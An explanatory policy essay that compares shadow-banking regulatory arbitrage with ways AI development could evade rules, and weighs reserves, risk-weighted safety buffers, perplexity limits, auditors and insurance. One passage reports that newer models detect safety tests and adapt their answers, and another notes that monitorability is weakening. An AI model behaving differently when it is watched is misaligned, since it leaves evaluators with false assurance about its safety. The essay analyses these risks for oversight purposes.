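A shadow bank does much the same job as an ordinary bank without taking deposits. It borrows for days or weeks from investors such as money market funds, which manage spare cash, and buys long-term loans or securities made from such loans. In *Shadow Banking*, Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues (2010) define shadow banks as lenders without explicit access to central bank loans or government guarantees such as deposit insurance. Many also escaped bank capital rules. In June 2007, shadow banking in the United States had liabilities of nearly $22 trillion, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional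 banks. The shadow banking figure counts some money more than once, because shadow banks often borrowed from one another.

A mortgage could pass through seven or more firms between the homeowner and the money market fund that supplied the cash. For example, one firm made the loan, another stored it, and an investment bank bundled it with others. The worst loans usually passed through the most firms because they needed more repackaging to look safe enough for a money market fund.

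### A vehicle that needed almost no capital

Suppose a bank sets up a separate company, called a conduit, to buy $10 billion of AAA mortgage securities. The conduit raises the money by selling commercial paper, debt that it must repay within about 30 days. The securities take three to five years to pay out, so the conduit has to keep selling new paper to repay the old. Investors buy it because the bank promises to repay them if the conduit can't.

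If the bank held the securities itself, with a risk weight of 20%, it would need $160 million of capital. Its promise to the conduit required at most a tenth as much, or $16 million, because regulators treated the promise as help with a temporary cash shortage. If the bank earns $20 million a year from the securities, its return on required capital is 12.5% when it holds them itself and at least 125% when the conduit holds them.

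Under the contracts, the bank did not have to pay if the conduit's assets had defaulted. But Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain that the contracts usually defined default by a slow-moving measure, such as the share of borrowers who were behind on their payments. The commercial paper almost always came due before the assets met that definition, so the bank had to repay it in full. The bank had a lower capital requirement because investors were supposed to bear some of the risk, but they bore very little.

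By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of this paper outstanding, more than the US government had in Treasury bills. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. Within a day, the extra interest that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. By December the amount outstanding had fallen to $833 billion.

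In the example, the bank now has to find up to $10 billion within weeks and take over the securities. If they are worth only $9 billion, it loses $1 billion, more than 60 times the capital it had to hold against the promise. Even if the securities have kept their value, the bank's capital requirement rises tenfold when new capital is hard to find. Pozsar and colleagues describe how an arrangement that saved banks capital can leave them short of it.

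Outside investors lost little. Only 2.5% of the commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and investors with the type of guarantee in the example got all their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming a loss of 5% to 15% on the conduits' assets. Share prices provide more direct evidence that the risk had stayed with the banks. In the three days around the start of the run, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a bank with no conduits.

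The banks seem to have used conduits largely to save capital. Large banks with little equity relative to their assets issued more paper with the capital-saving guarantee, but not more of the other kinds. Growth stalled in 2001, when regulators considered raising the capital requirement after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles. It resumed in 2004, after regulators decided against a large increase. Banks from Spain and Portugal, where regulators gave no such relief, did not sponsor conduits. Any one of these patterns could have another cause, but they are unlikely to have all appeared together by coincidence.

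Other shadow banks had better reasons to exist. Finance companies, for example, had long lent to airlines and to car buyers with poor credit, whom banks tended to avoid. But much of the system depended on private firms' promises to cover losses, and those firms had underestimated how many loans would default together. The run ended only after the Federal Reserve and other agencies had publicly backed every step of the lending chain.

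### AIG

The insurance group AIG was one of the largest sellers of credit default swaps, which are promises to cover losses if a borrower defaults. State regulators supervised its American insurance companies, but not its derivatives unit, AIG Financial Products, which worked mainly from Connecticut and London. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency for savings banks, oversaw the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank. The agency's director later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG might owe on its swaps.

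A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At the end of 2007, AIG Financial Products had sold protection on more than $500 billion of debt, mostly in the top layers, which are the last to take losses.

About $379 billion of this protection served mainly to reduce the capital requirements of banks, most of them European. Under the first Basel accord, a guarantee from another regulated bank cut the risk weight of a company loan from 100% to 20%, which lowered the capital required for every $100 of loans from $8 to $1.60. AIG could offer this reduction through Banque AIG, a French bank it owned. The European banks kept the loans but no longer held most of the capital behind them, and AIG set aside no reserves for the losses it had promised to cover.

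These swaps cost AIG very little in the end. The swaps that nearly destroyed the company covered about $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are securities made from layers of other securities, in this case largely mortgage bonds.

An insurer selling ordinary policies on this scale would have needed reserves. But the law did not treat swaps as insurance, and in 2000 Congress had exempted most privately traded derivatives from federal regulation. AIG also thought it needed no reserves because its model gave 99.85% confidence that the protected layers would never suffer a real loss.

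The model covered only defaults. Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over collateral if the CDOs fell in price or if a rating agency downgraded AIG. A 10% fall in the price of $78 billion of CDOs could therefore require up to $7.8 billion in cash, even if every CDO was still paying. AIG's chief executive and chief risk officer told the Commission they had not known about the collateral terms until the first demands arrived.

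Goldman Sachs asked AIG for $1.8 billion in collateral in July 2007. AIG disputed Goldman's prices and handed over $450 million, but the demands kept growing for more than a year. On 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the main rating agencies downgraded AIG. The downgrades entitled its customers to more than $10 billion in additional collateral.

AIG's life insurers were facing a run at the same time. They had lent bonds to banks and brokers in exchange for cash, which the borrowers could reclaim at short notice by returning the bonds. Insurers usually keep such cash in safe, short-term investments, but AIG had put most of it into mortgage securities. When the borrowers wanted their money back, AIG could not sell the securities for enough to repay them.

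*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) puts AIG's losses at more than $30 billion on the CDO swaps and at least $21 billion on securities lending, enough to threaten the solvency of its life insurers. State regulators supervised those insurers, so gaps in regulatory coverage explain only part of AIG's collapse.

On 16 September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80%. Total commitments later reached about $182 billion. Some of the money bought CDOs from AIG's customers, who received the CDOs' full face value when the collateral they already held is counted.

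### Insolvent or only short of cash?

Some of AIG's defenders say that it was solvent but ran out of cash. Its insurance businesses were valuable, many of the mortgage securities later recovered, and by the end of 2012 the government had made a profit of about $23 billion on the rescue. On this view, AIG was like the bank in the first section that fails because it has to sell sound loans in a hurry.

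McDonald and Paulson tested the claim that the securities were "money-good", meaning they would eventually pay in full. They found that many had suffered permanent write-downs, and concluded that AIG had problems with both cash and solvency. AIG's accounts also suggest a solvency problem, since it began 2008 with about $96 billion in capital and lost about $99 billion that year. Some of that loss came from panic prices and the cost of the rescue, so the figure overstates how much the assets would have lost in a calm market.

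The government's profit is weak evidence that AIG was solvent in September 2008. The government could wait years for AIG's assets to recover, and its support for the rest of the financial system helped them recover. A private lender would have had neither advantage. AIG tried to raise the money privately and failed.

### Why a rule can push an activity away

A rule that makes an activity more expensive for regulated firms creates a reason to do it outside the rules. Suppose a bank needs $8 of capital for a $100 loan, its owners expect a 12% return, and it can borrow at 4%. Using the owners' money instead of debt adds $0.64 a year to the cost of the loan. If the requirement rises to $12, the extra cost is $0.96. An unregulated lender that needs no capital, but whose running costs on the same loan are $0.80 a year higher, can compete only after the requirement rises.

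Pozsar and colleagues expected stricter standards for banks and insurers to make shadow banking more profitable for this reason. Rules can also move money from one regulated investment to another. Esho and colleagues list the US reform of money market funds in October 2016 as a market stress because it led investors to shift large sums from one type of fund to another.

Moving risk to a new lender can make the financial system safer if that lender is better able to bear losses. A pension fund that buys a ten-year loan with money it won't need for ten years cannot suffer a run on that money. The conduits were dangerous because the bank had promised to take the assets back, so it still bore the risk but no longer held most of the capital against it.

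### Closing the gaps

US regulators ended the special treatment of conduits in 2010. That year Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and required firms to put many standard swaps through a clearing house. The clearing house becomes the seller to every buyer and the buyer from every seller. It collects collateral when a trade begins and more each day as prices move, and its members pay into a fund that covers losses if one of them defaults.

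If AIG had had to post even 2% collateral at the outset, its $78 billion of CDO swaps would have tied up about $1.6 billion. It would probably have sold fewer of them, and someone outside the firm would have seen the total. But clearing houses generally take only standard contracts, and AIG's CDO swaps were custom-made. Regulators have since introduced separate collateral rules for swaps that do not go through a clearing house. Clearing also concentrates risk in a few institutions, which demand more cash when markets are volatile and members are least able to pay.

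Dodd-Frank also created a council of regulators that can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. The council designated AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE sold most of its finance business and got off the list, so in that case designation probably did reduce the danger. A court released MetLife and the council released the other two, leaving none of the four on the list by the end of 2018. The power to designate firms is of little use if each new government changes its mind about using it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that the council tightened its approach to designation in 2023 and that a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this.

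### Where the risk is now

The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, reports that non-banks held $256.8 trillion at the end of 2024, or 51% of the world's financial assets. Their assets grew by 9.4% that year, twice as fast as those of banks. But this total includes pension funds, insurers and ordinary share funds, many of which are closely regulated and unlikely to suffer a run.

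The FSB's narrower measure, which covers non-banks whose lending creates risks like those of banks, is a better guide to the danger. The FSB's *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025) puts it at $76.3 trillion, up 12.7% in a year. About three-quarters of this is in investment funds and similar vehicles whose investors might all try to withdraw at once. The measure does not account for safeguards already in place, so it may overstate the risk. Its main strength is that it classifies firms by what they do, which makes it harder for them to escape notice by choosing a different legal form.

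Most private credit falls outside even this measure, because its lenders are not generally prone to runs. Private credit here means direct loans from non-banks to medium-sized companies. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimates the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. About $1 trillion of that is in the United States, where the market has tripled since 2019. An industry body puts the total at $3.5 trillion, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks’ Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026). The estimates differ partly because there is no common definition of private credit.

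Tighter bank rules since the crisis are one cause of this growth, along with low interest rates, the expansion of private equity and borrowers who want faster decisions. Nobody has separated these causes well enough to say how much lending the rules pushed out of banks. The borrowers tend to have more debt than comparable companies in public markets, and more of them now add interest to what they owe instead of paying it. The market has not been through a long recession at its present size.

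Banks are still exposed to some of the risk. Authorities can identify about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, but the FSB (2026) cites commercial estimates of $270 billion to $500 billion. Even the higher figure is small next to banks' total assets, but it leaves out other links, such as credit lines to companies that also borrow from the funds. Banks are also using more synthetic risk transfers, in which they pay investors to cover losses on a set of loans and so need less capital. European banks bought swaps from AIG for the same purpose before 2008. Investors now often put up the money in advance, which is much safer, but if they borrowed it from banks, some of the risk returns to the banking system.

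Insurers have also become large investors in private credit. Insurance Journal reports that it may make up around 10% of life insurers' portfolios. If an insurer had 10% of its assets in these loans and capital equal to 8% of its assets, a one-fifth fall in the loans' value would wipe out a quarter of its capital. Private equity firms own some insurers and can use the insurers' money to make such loans. The FSB warns that this may create risks that are hard to detect.

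Life insurers can also pass annuities, and the investments that back them, to a reinsurer, often in an offshore centre such as Bermuda. Suppose an insurer transfers $1 billion of annuities that would require $80 million of capital at home but require only $40 million at the reinsurer. If the reinsurer fails when the investments are worth $900 million, the insurer still owes its customers the full $1 billion. It has to take the annuities back with a $100 million shortfall and without the capital it used to hold against them. The FSB lists these arrangements among the indirect links between insurers and private credit. They have the same weakness as the conduits, but the trouble would probably develop more slowly because annuity holders can't withdraw their money overnight.

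### Where AI development could escape the rules

AI rules are much newer than bank rules, so developers have had less reason and less time to avoid them. An activity outside the rules shows only that risk could move there. To establish that it has moved, researchers would need evidence that someone changed what they did because of a rule, as the conduit sponsors did.

AI developers often use their most capable models for their own research and programming before releasing them. Mehta, who proposes safety buffers for such models, points out that most product rules apply only on release. The EU's AI Act places some duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models before release, but tools that a company never means to sell remain largely outside formal regulation.

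So far this is only an opportunity for risk to move outside the rules, since developers would test and use new models internally whatever the law required. If the gap between internal use and release grew after release rules became stricter, that would suggest risk had moved, though a developer might also be fixing a security problem or protecting a commercial lead. Either way, models can cause harm before release, as when OpenAI's agents left posts on a German wiki.

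Risk from AI could move to developers below the size thresholds in the rules. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25 training operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company could deliberately stay just below a threshold, or train a smaller model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computation.

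Dangerous models could also fall below the threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 next year and about 3 × 10^24 the year after. A regulator could look for deliberate avoidance by checking whether unusually many models fall just under the threshold. Without such a check, the thresholds are another gap that risk could move through, with no evidence that it has. Regulators could narrow the gap by also testing what smaller models can do, much as the FSB looks at what a firm does instead of what it is called.

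Anyone can download open-weight models, run them privately and try to remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores published by the firm Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a regulator keeps a closed model off the market for six months of safety tests, an open model of similar ability could appear halfway through. The lag may be longer or shorter for a particular danger, because the benchmarks measure general ability.

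The AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk apply to open models too. But while a regulator can order a company to withdraw its own service, nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The short gap between open and closed models means that users who want to avoid a closed model's restrictions have an alternative. It does not show that safety rules caused them to switch, and developers have other reasons to publish weights, such as winning customers from better-known rivals.

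No binding international limit on frontier AI exists yet, so nobody can have moved to a country outside such an agreement to escape it. But differences between national rules have already affected where companies offer their products. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a model that handles both images and text from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation there. This isn't evidence that rules affect where dangerous models are developed.

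Spain and Portugal kept their banks out of the conduit business by refusing the capital relief that other countries allowed. Their rules worked because each regulator had authority over the banks whose money was at stake. An AI regulator can similarly control the developers in its own country and the products that foreign developers sell there. It has much less power over an attacker abroad who uses a model that another country allows.

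## Could AI developers be held to safety buffers?

A bank's buffer is capital, which absorbs losses. Some proposals would likewise make AI developers hold money to cover harm their models might do. In other proposals, the buffer is extra testing, outside audits and limits on what a model may do, all of which increase with the danger.

### Money held against harm

In July 2026, a former investment-bank trader who is now an AI researcher proposed that developers hold reserves in proportion to the risk that their models are misaligned. Developers would set aside a share of their revenue from tokens, the small chunks of text that models process and developers charge for. The proposal's percentages were illustrative.

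| Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of token revenue |
|---|---|
| Narrow use, with formal proofs covering more than 80% of outputs | 1–3% |
| General model that has passed standard tests and outside attempts to break its safeguards | 5–10% |
| Highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

The trader was mainly concerned with incentives. Developers pay their own safety researchers partly in company shares, which weakens the researchers' independence. If developers had to set aside more money for riskier models, investors would also have a reason to care about safety.

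Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year from selling tokens, its owners expect a 12% return, and the reserve earns 4% in government bonds. A reserve of 30% of revenue is $6 billion, and the 8-point gap in returns costs the owners $480 million a year. If the developer made its model safe enough for a 10% reserve, the cost would fall to $160 million. The $320 million saved would pay for a lot of testing, but it is only 1.6% of revenue. A developer that expected to earn 10% more from the riskier model would probably accept the larger reserve.

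One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose direct financial risks, whereas people who worry about misaligned AI mostly fear extinction and damage to livelihoods. The trader agreed that these dangers matter more, but replied that the financial side is tangible and probably policymakers' only means of putting pressure on developers. The trader argued that fines would work less well because developers would not set money aside for them in advance.

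This is a reasonable case for requiring reserves as an incentive, but not for relying on them as protection. A $6 billion reserve could not undo the deaths from a $100 billion biological attack, and it would cover only 6% of the cost.

Reserves would also work less automatically than bank capital. A bank takes the loss when a borrower defaults, but a developer whose model harms a stranger loses nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay. A developer would have to hold the reserve in assets that are easy to sell, since it could otherwise count shareholders' money that it had already spent on chips. A reserve based on token revenue would be zero for a model that a developer uses only internally or gives away.

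### Safety work that grows with risk

Mehta proposes buffers made of safety work and operating limits, for models that developers use internally. Three measures would set their size.

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) is a rough estimate of how much damage a model could do if it were misaligned:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, with 1 set by the most autonomous system in the industry so far. R is its reach on a similar scale, based on how many users and other systems it can affect. A model in a sealed test environment would have almost no reach, but a highly capable one could gain it quickly, so Mehta sets a minimum R for highly capable models.

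Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) measure how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each tester's hours count in proportion to their independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals has an access weight of 1, while an hour with only the public interface has a weight of 0.2.

The alignment robustness score (ARS), from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

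Mehta works through a hypothetical example, Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside one company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The best estimates of its autonomy and reach are 0.70 and 0.15, which give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can access, so the estimates could be as high as 0.85 and 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values and gets 6.4 × 10^25. The incomplete disclosure therefore moves Model X into the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25.

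| Testers of Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **1,680** | | | **588** |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, and Model X is 412 short. The developer's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to close the gap, while the national institute could close it in 412 if it had full access. The weights therefore give developers a reason to grant access to outside testers. Model X's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks. The developer must stop the model from writing to the company's software pipeline until an independent audit, restrict its network connections, and give it no new users or tools for now.

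ECAR has a weakness that could be serious: it measures autonomy relative to the industry's leader, so Model X can move to a lower tier without becoming safer. If a rival builds a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, the upper estimate of Model X's autonomy falls from 0.85 to 0.425 and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10^25, well below the strictest tier. Mehta regards this adjustment as an advantage for supervising a whole industry, but a fixed scale would be safer for judging a single model.

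### Tightening the rules when progress speeds up

Basel III includes a buffer that grows during credit booms. Regulators track how far the ratio of lending to the size of the economy has risen above its usual level, then decide how much extra capital banks need. Mehta suggests a similar measure for AI, the Capability Surge Index, based mainly on how fast the leading developers' combined ECAR is rising. If every system became more autonomous at the same rate, ECAR would not reflect the change, so the index also uses tests of dangerous capabilities and scores on agent benchmarks. The regulator would look at changes over the previous weeks or few quarters, and could act immediately if a model crossed a preset danger threshold.

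Mehta would relax the requirements when progress slows, partly so that they survive changes of government. But banks relax their buffers in a downturn because they need the capital to absorb losses and keep lending. A pause in AI progress does not make existing models less dangerous. It could justify letting developers expand a model's use faster, since testers would have time to catch up, but not easing the limits on what a dangerous model can access.

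Basel III also sets stricter requirements for banks whose failure would threaten the financial system. Mehta proposes a similar tier for systemically important AI institutions, which would have larger buffers because of their overall size and influence, regardless of how any one model scores.

Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail:

- Developers could gain too much influence over the regulator.
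- The state could abuse the scheme, for example by demanding secret access to models.
- Compliance costs could shut out small developers.
- Developers could move to countries with weaker rules.
- The rules could slow useful research or drive it underground.
- Developers could rush to pass a threshold before stricter buffers arrive, or hide their progress.
- Developers could improve their scores without reducing the risk.

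Mehta considers the last of these the most important and borrows the remedies from Basel. Regulators would publish standard tables for autonomy and reach, which would limit how low a developer's own estimates could go. Developers would disclose both the standard figures and their own, and outside auditors could check them. This would make it harder to understate risk, but banks' standard weights are based on long records of defaults, and nobody has a similar record for AI.

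### Do the scores predict harm?

There is no evidence yet that any of the three measures predicts real harm. Mehta's paper contains no experiments, and its weights and thresholds are placeholders. Mehta proposes exercises that simulate incidents, such as an insider stealing a model, to measure how quickly developers and officials respond. These exercises would not test whether a model with a low robustness score is more likely to cause harm.

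As a first test, researchers could score models already in use and check whether those with worse scores take more unauthorised actions per million tasks. A positive result would suggest that the scores predict everyday misbehaviour, but catastrophes might have different causes.

Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give false assurance. Auditors can check a bank's capital against its accounts, but no such accounts exist for AI capability. Markets do not constantly reprice the risk a developer poses, and no central bank can step in after a misaligned system has spread. Mehta proposes treating the scores as first attempts at measurement and dropping them if trials show they don't work. This is sensible as long as regulators don't let a good score justify a release in the meantime.

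### Developers that mark their own work

Banks tended to report lower risk when they were short of capital. By the same logic, an AI developer that is behind its rivals or running out of money has the most reason to give its models good safety ratings, so a regulator should check its ratings most closely.

Developers still largely assess themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. If that access includes the models' internals, Mehta's access weights would count each hour of the evaluators' work five times as much as an hour with the public interface.

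Outside testers have a problem that bank supervisors do not, because an AI model may change its answers when it is tested, while a mortgage borrower does not become more reliable when someone checks the bank's model. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may give the answers evaluators expect.

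Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, its measured rate is 0.95%, about a fifth of the true rate. More hours of the same testing would make this estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 5%. The testing would still add red-team hours and produce a high robustness score, so the model's buffer would shrink. Testers need tasks that the model cannot distinguish from real work, and regulators should give less credit for tests that it recognises.

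Monitoring after release may not make up for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening in the unreleased models the institute tested.

### One simple limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders backed a much simpler measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well they predict text. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, though these limits could loosen as safety methods improve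 (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

To calculate perplexity, a developer gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the loss, is:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower L means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have an L of 0.69. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's figures, and the last column converts them into probabilities.

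| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

A perplexity limit resembles the leverage ratio for banks because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of how dangerous a model is. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

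But perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens and has an L of 0.80, while another splits it into 1,700 tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well. The second model's L is 0.61, so it would break a limit of 0.68 that the first model meets. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

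More seriously, perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change it by adjusting their training or the format of the test, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

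oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, gives examples. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of general capability. The OpenAI models varied even more.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. This is strong evidence against using perplexity alone. A flat leverage ratio has a similar flaw, because it encourages banks to choose riskier loans.

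A perplexity limit could still slow AI progress. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have gained capability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take almost two years under the limit. But the result may not apply to closed models, and developers might put far more effort into reinforcement learning once pretraining was capped.

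Pachocki and Kaplan both want more than one measurement, so their positions are closer than they may seem. Kaplan's alternatives include overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Basel III combines a simple limit with a risk-based one, and AI regulators could do the same. A perplexity limit would catch a big advance in pretraining even if a developer's safety scores looked good, while capability tests would catch gains from reinforcement learning.

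### Auditors under the White House accord

Under the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, use an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The accord creates no new legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

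In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

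If a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has the same reason to be lenient as credit rating agencies had before 2008. A regulator could reduce this by assigning the auditors or by approving them and paying them from an industry levy. The auditors also need good access. Under Mehta's weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing through the public interface would count as only 200 hours.

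### Could the rules spread as Basel's did?

The six companies are all American, so the accord leaves out developers elsewhere. The Basel accords show that an international standard can spread from a small group without a global regulator. They began with the G10, a group of rich countries with most of the world's banking capital. The United States pressed for a common capital standard partly because it feared that Japanese banks were gaining an advantage from laxer rules at home. The Basel Committee cannot force any country to adopt its rules, but more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted them to varying degrees.

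Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few countries, and their governments have the same worry about foreign rivals. Mehta thinks an agreement between the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would strongly discourage developers from moving to avoid the rules. Countries could recognise one another's audits and use export controls to pressure those that stayed out.

Bank regulators largely agreed on what a banking crisis was and had already lived through several. Governments agree much less on which AI dangers matter most, and waiting to learn from a series of catastrophes would be too dangerous. The Basel Committee was also slow. It produced its first capital accord in 1988, 14 years after the collapse of Herstatt Bank led to its creation. At that pace, an AI standard begun in 2026 would arrive in 2040.

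Governments could adopt a simpler standard much sooner and improve it over time, just as bank regulators started with the crude Basel I and have revised it repeatedly. They could begin by agreeing on what developers must report and how outsiders may test their models, which would give governments comparable data before they had to set a limit. They would also need a way to tighten the rules between revisions, because developers can release a new generation of models within months.

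## Could insurers discipline AI developers?

An insurer has a financial reason to prevent AI harms as soon as it agrees to cover them, whereas governments may take years to agree on rules. It can charge risky customers more, inspect them, require precautions before it sells a policy, and refuse to pay if a customer breaks the terms. Insurers also fund safety research. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) reports that the mutual encouraged Philadelphians to build in brick and spread methods of preventing fires. Insurers later funded a laboratory that certifies electrical products and an institute that rates cars for safety.

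An insurer may pay for precautions that its customers would not buy themselves. Suppose fireproofing a house costs $2,000 and prevents expected damage of $1,500 to that house and $1,000 to its neighbours. The owner would lose $500 on the work. An insurer that covers the whole street would save $2,500 in expected claims, so it could pay for the work and still gain $500.

Insurers can also make public rules more effective. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce safety codes, then set prices accordingly. As a result, US state and local governments almost always adopt these codes.

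It is harder to say how much harm insurers have prevented. Deaths per mile driven in the United States fell by 90% over the 20th century, and insurers pressed for airbags and safer car designs, but roads, medical care and traffic laws also improved.

### When cover makes people careless

Insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, because a customer who will not bear a loss has less reason to prevent it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if customers were taking too little care before they bought it and the insurer's efforts to make them careful more than offset the moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up. The company did not fund the research, but it would probably benefit if governments required developers to buy insurance.

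Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs other people $200 billion. A safeguard that halved that chance would save society an average of $100 million a year.

| Developer's insurance | What the safeguard saves the developer each year |
|---|---|
| None | $25 million |
| $200 billion of cover, at a price that ignores safeguards | $0 |
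| $200 billion of cover, at a price that reflects safeguards | $100 million |
| $5 billion of cover, at a price that reflects safeguards | $27.5 million |

Without insurance, the developer can lose only its own $50 billion, so it ignores three-quarters of the harm. If the safeguard costs $60 million a year, the developer will buy it only if it has full cover and its premium depends on its safeguards. With full cover at a fixed premium, it has no financial reason to buy even a $1 million safeguard. The $5 billion policy barely changes its incentives, however accurately the insurer prices it.

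Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the developer's customers. If a chatbot often gives wrong answers, its users can switch to another one, so the developer already has a reason to fix it. The victims of a cyberattack can't punish the developer this way. Companies and individuals also tend to neglect rare disasters, but an insurer that has promised to pay for one has a reason to think about it.

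### Could developers pay for the harm?

The developer in the first row of the table is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay all the damages it might owe. Whether the leading developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would easily pay for a repeat of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that cost about $10 billion worldwide. But it is less than 1% of the estimated $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, so much of the cash could be gone by the time a court awarded damages.

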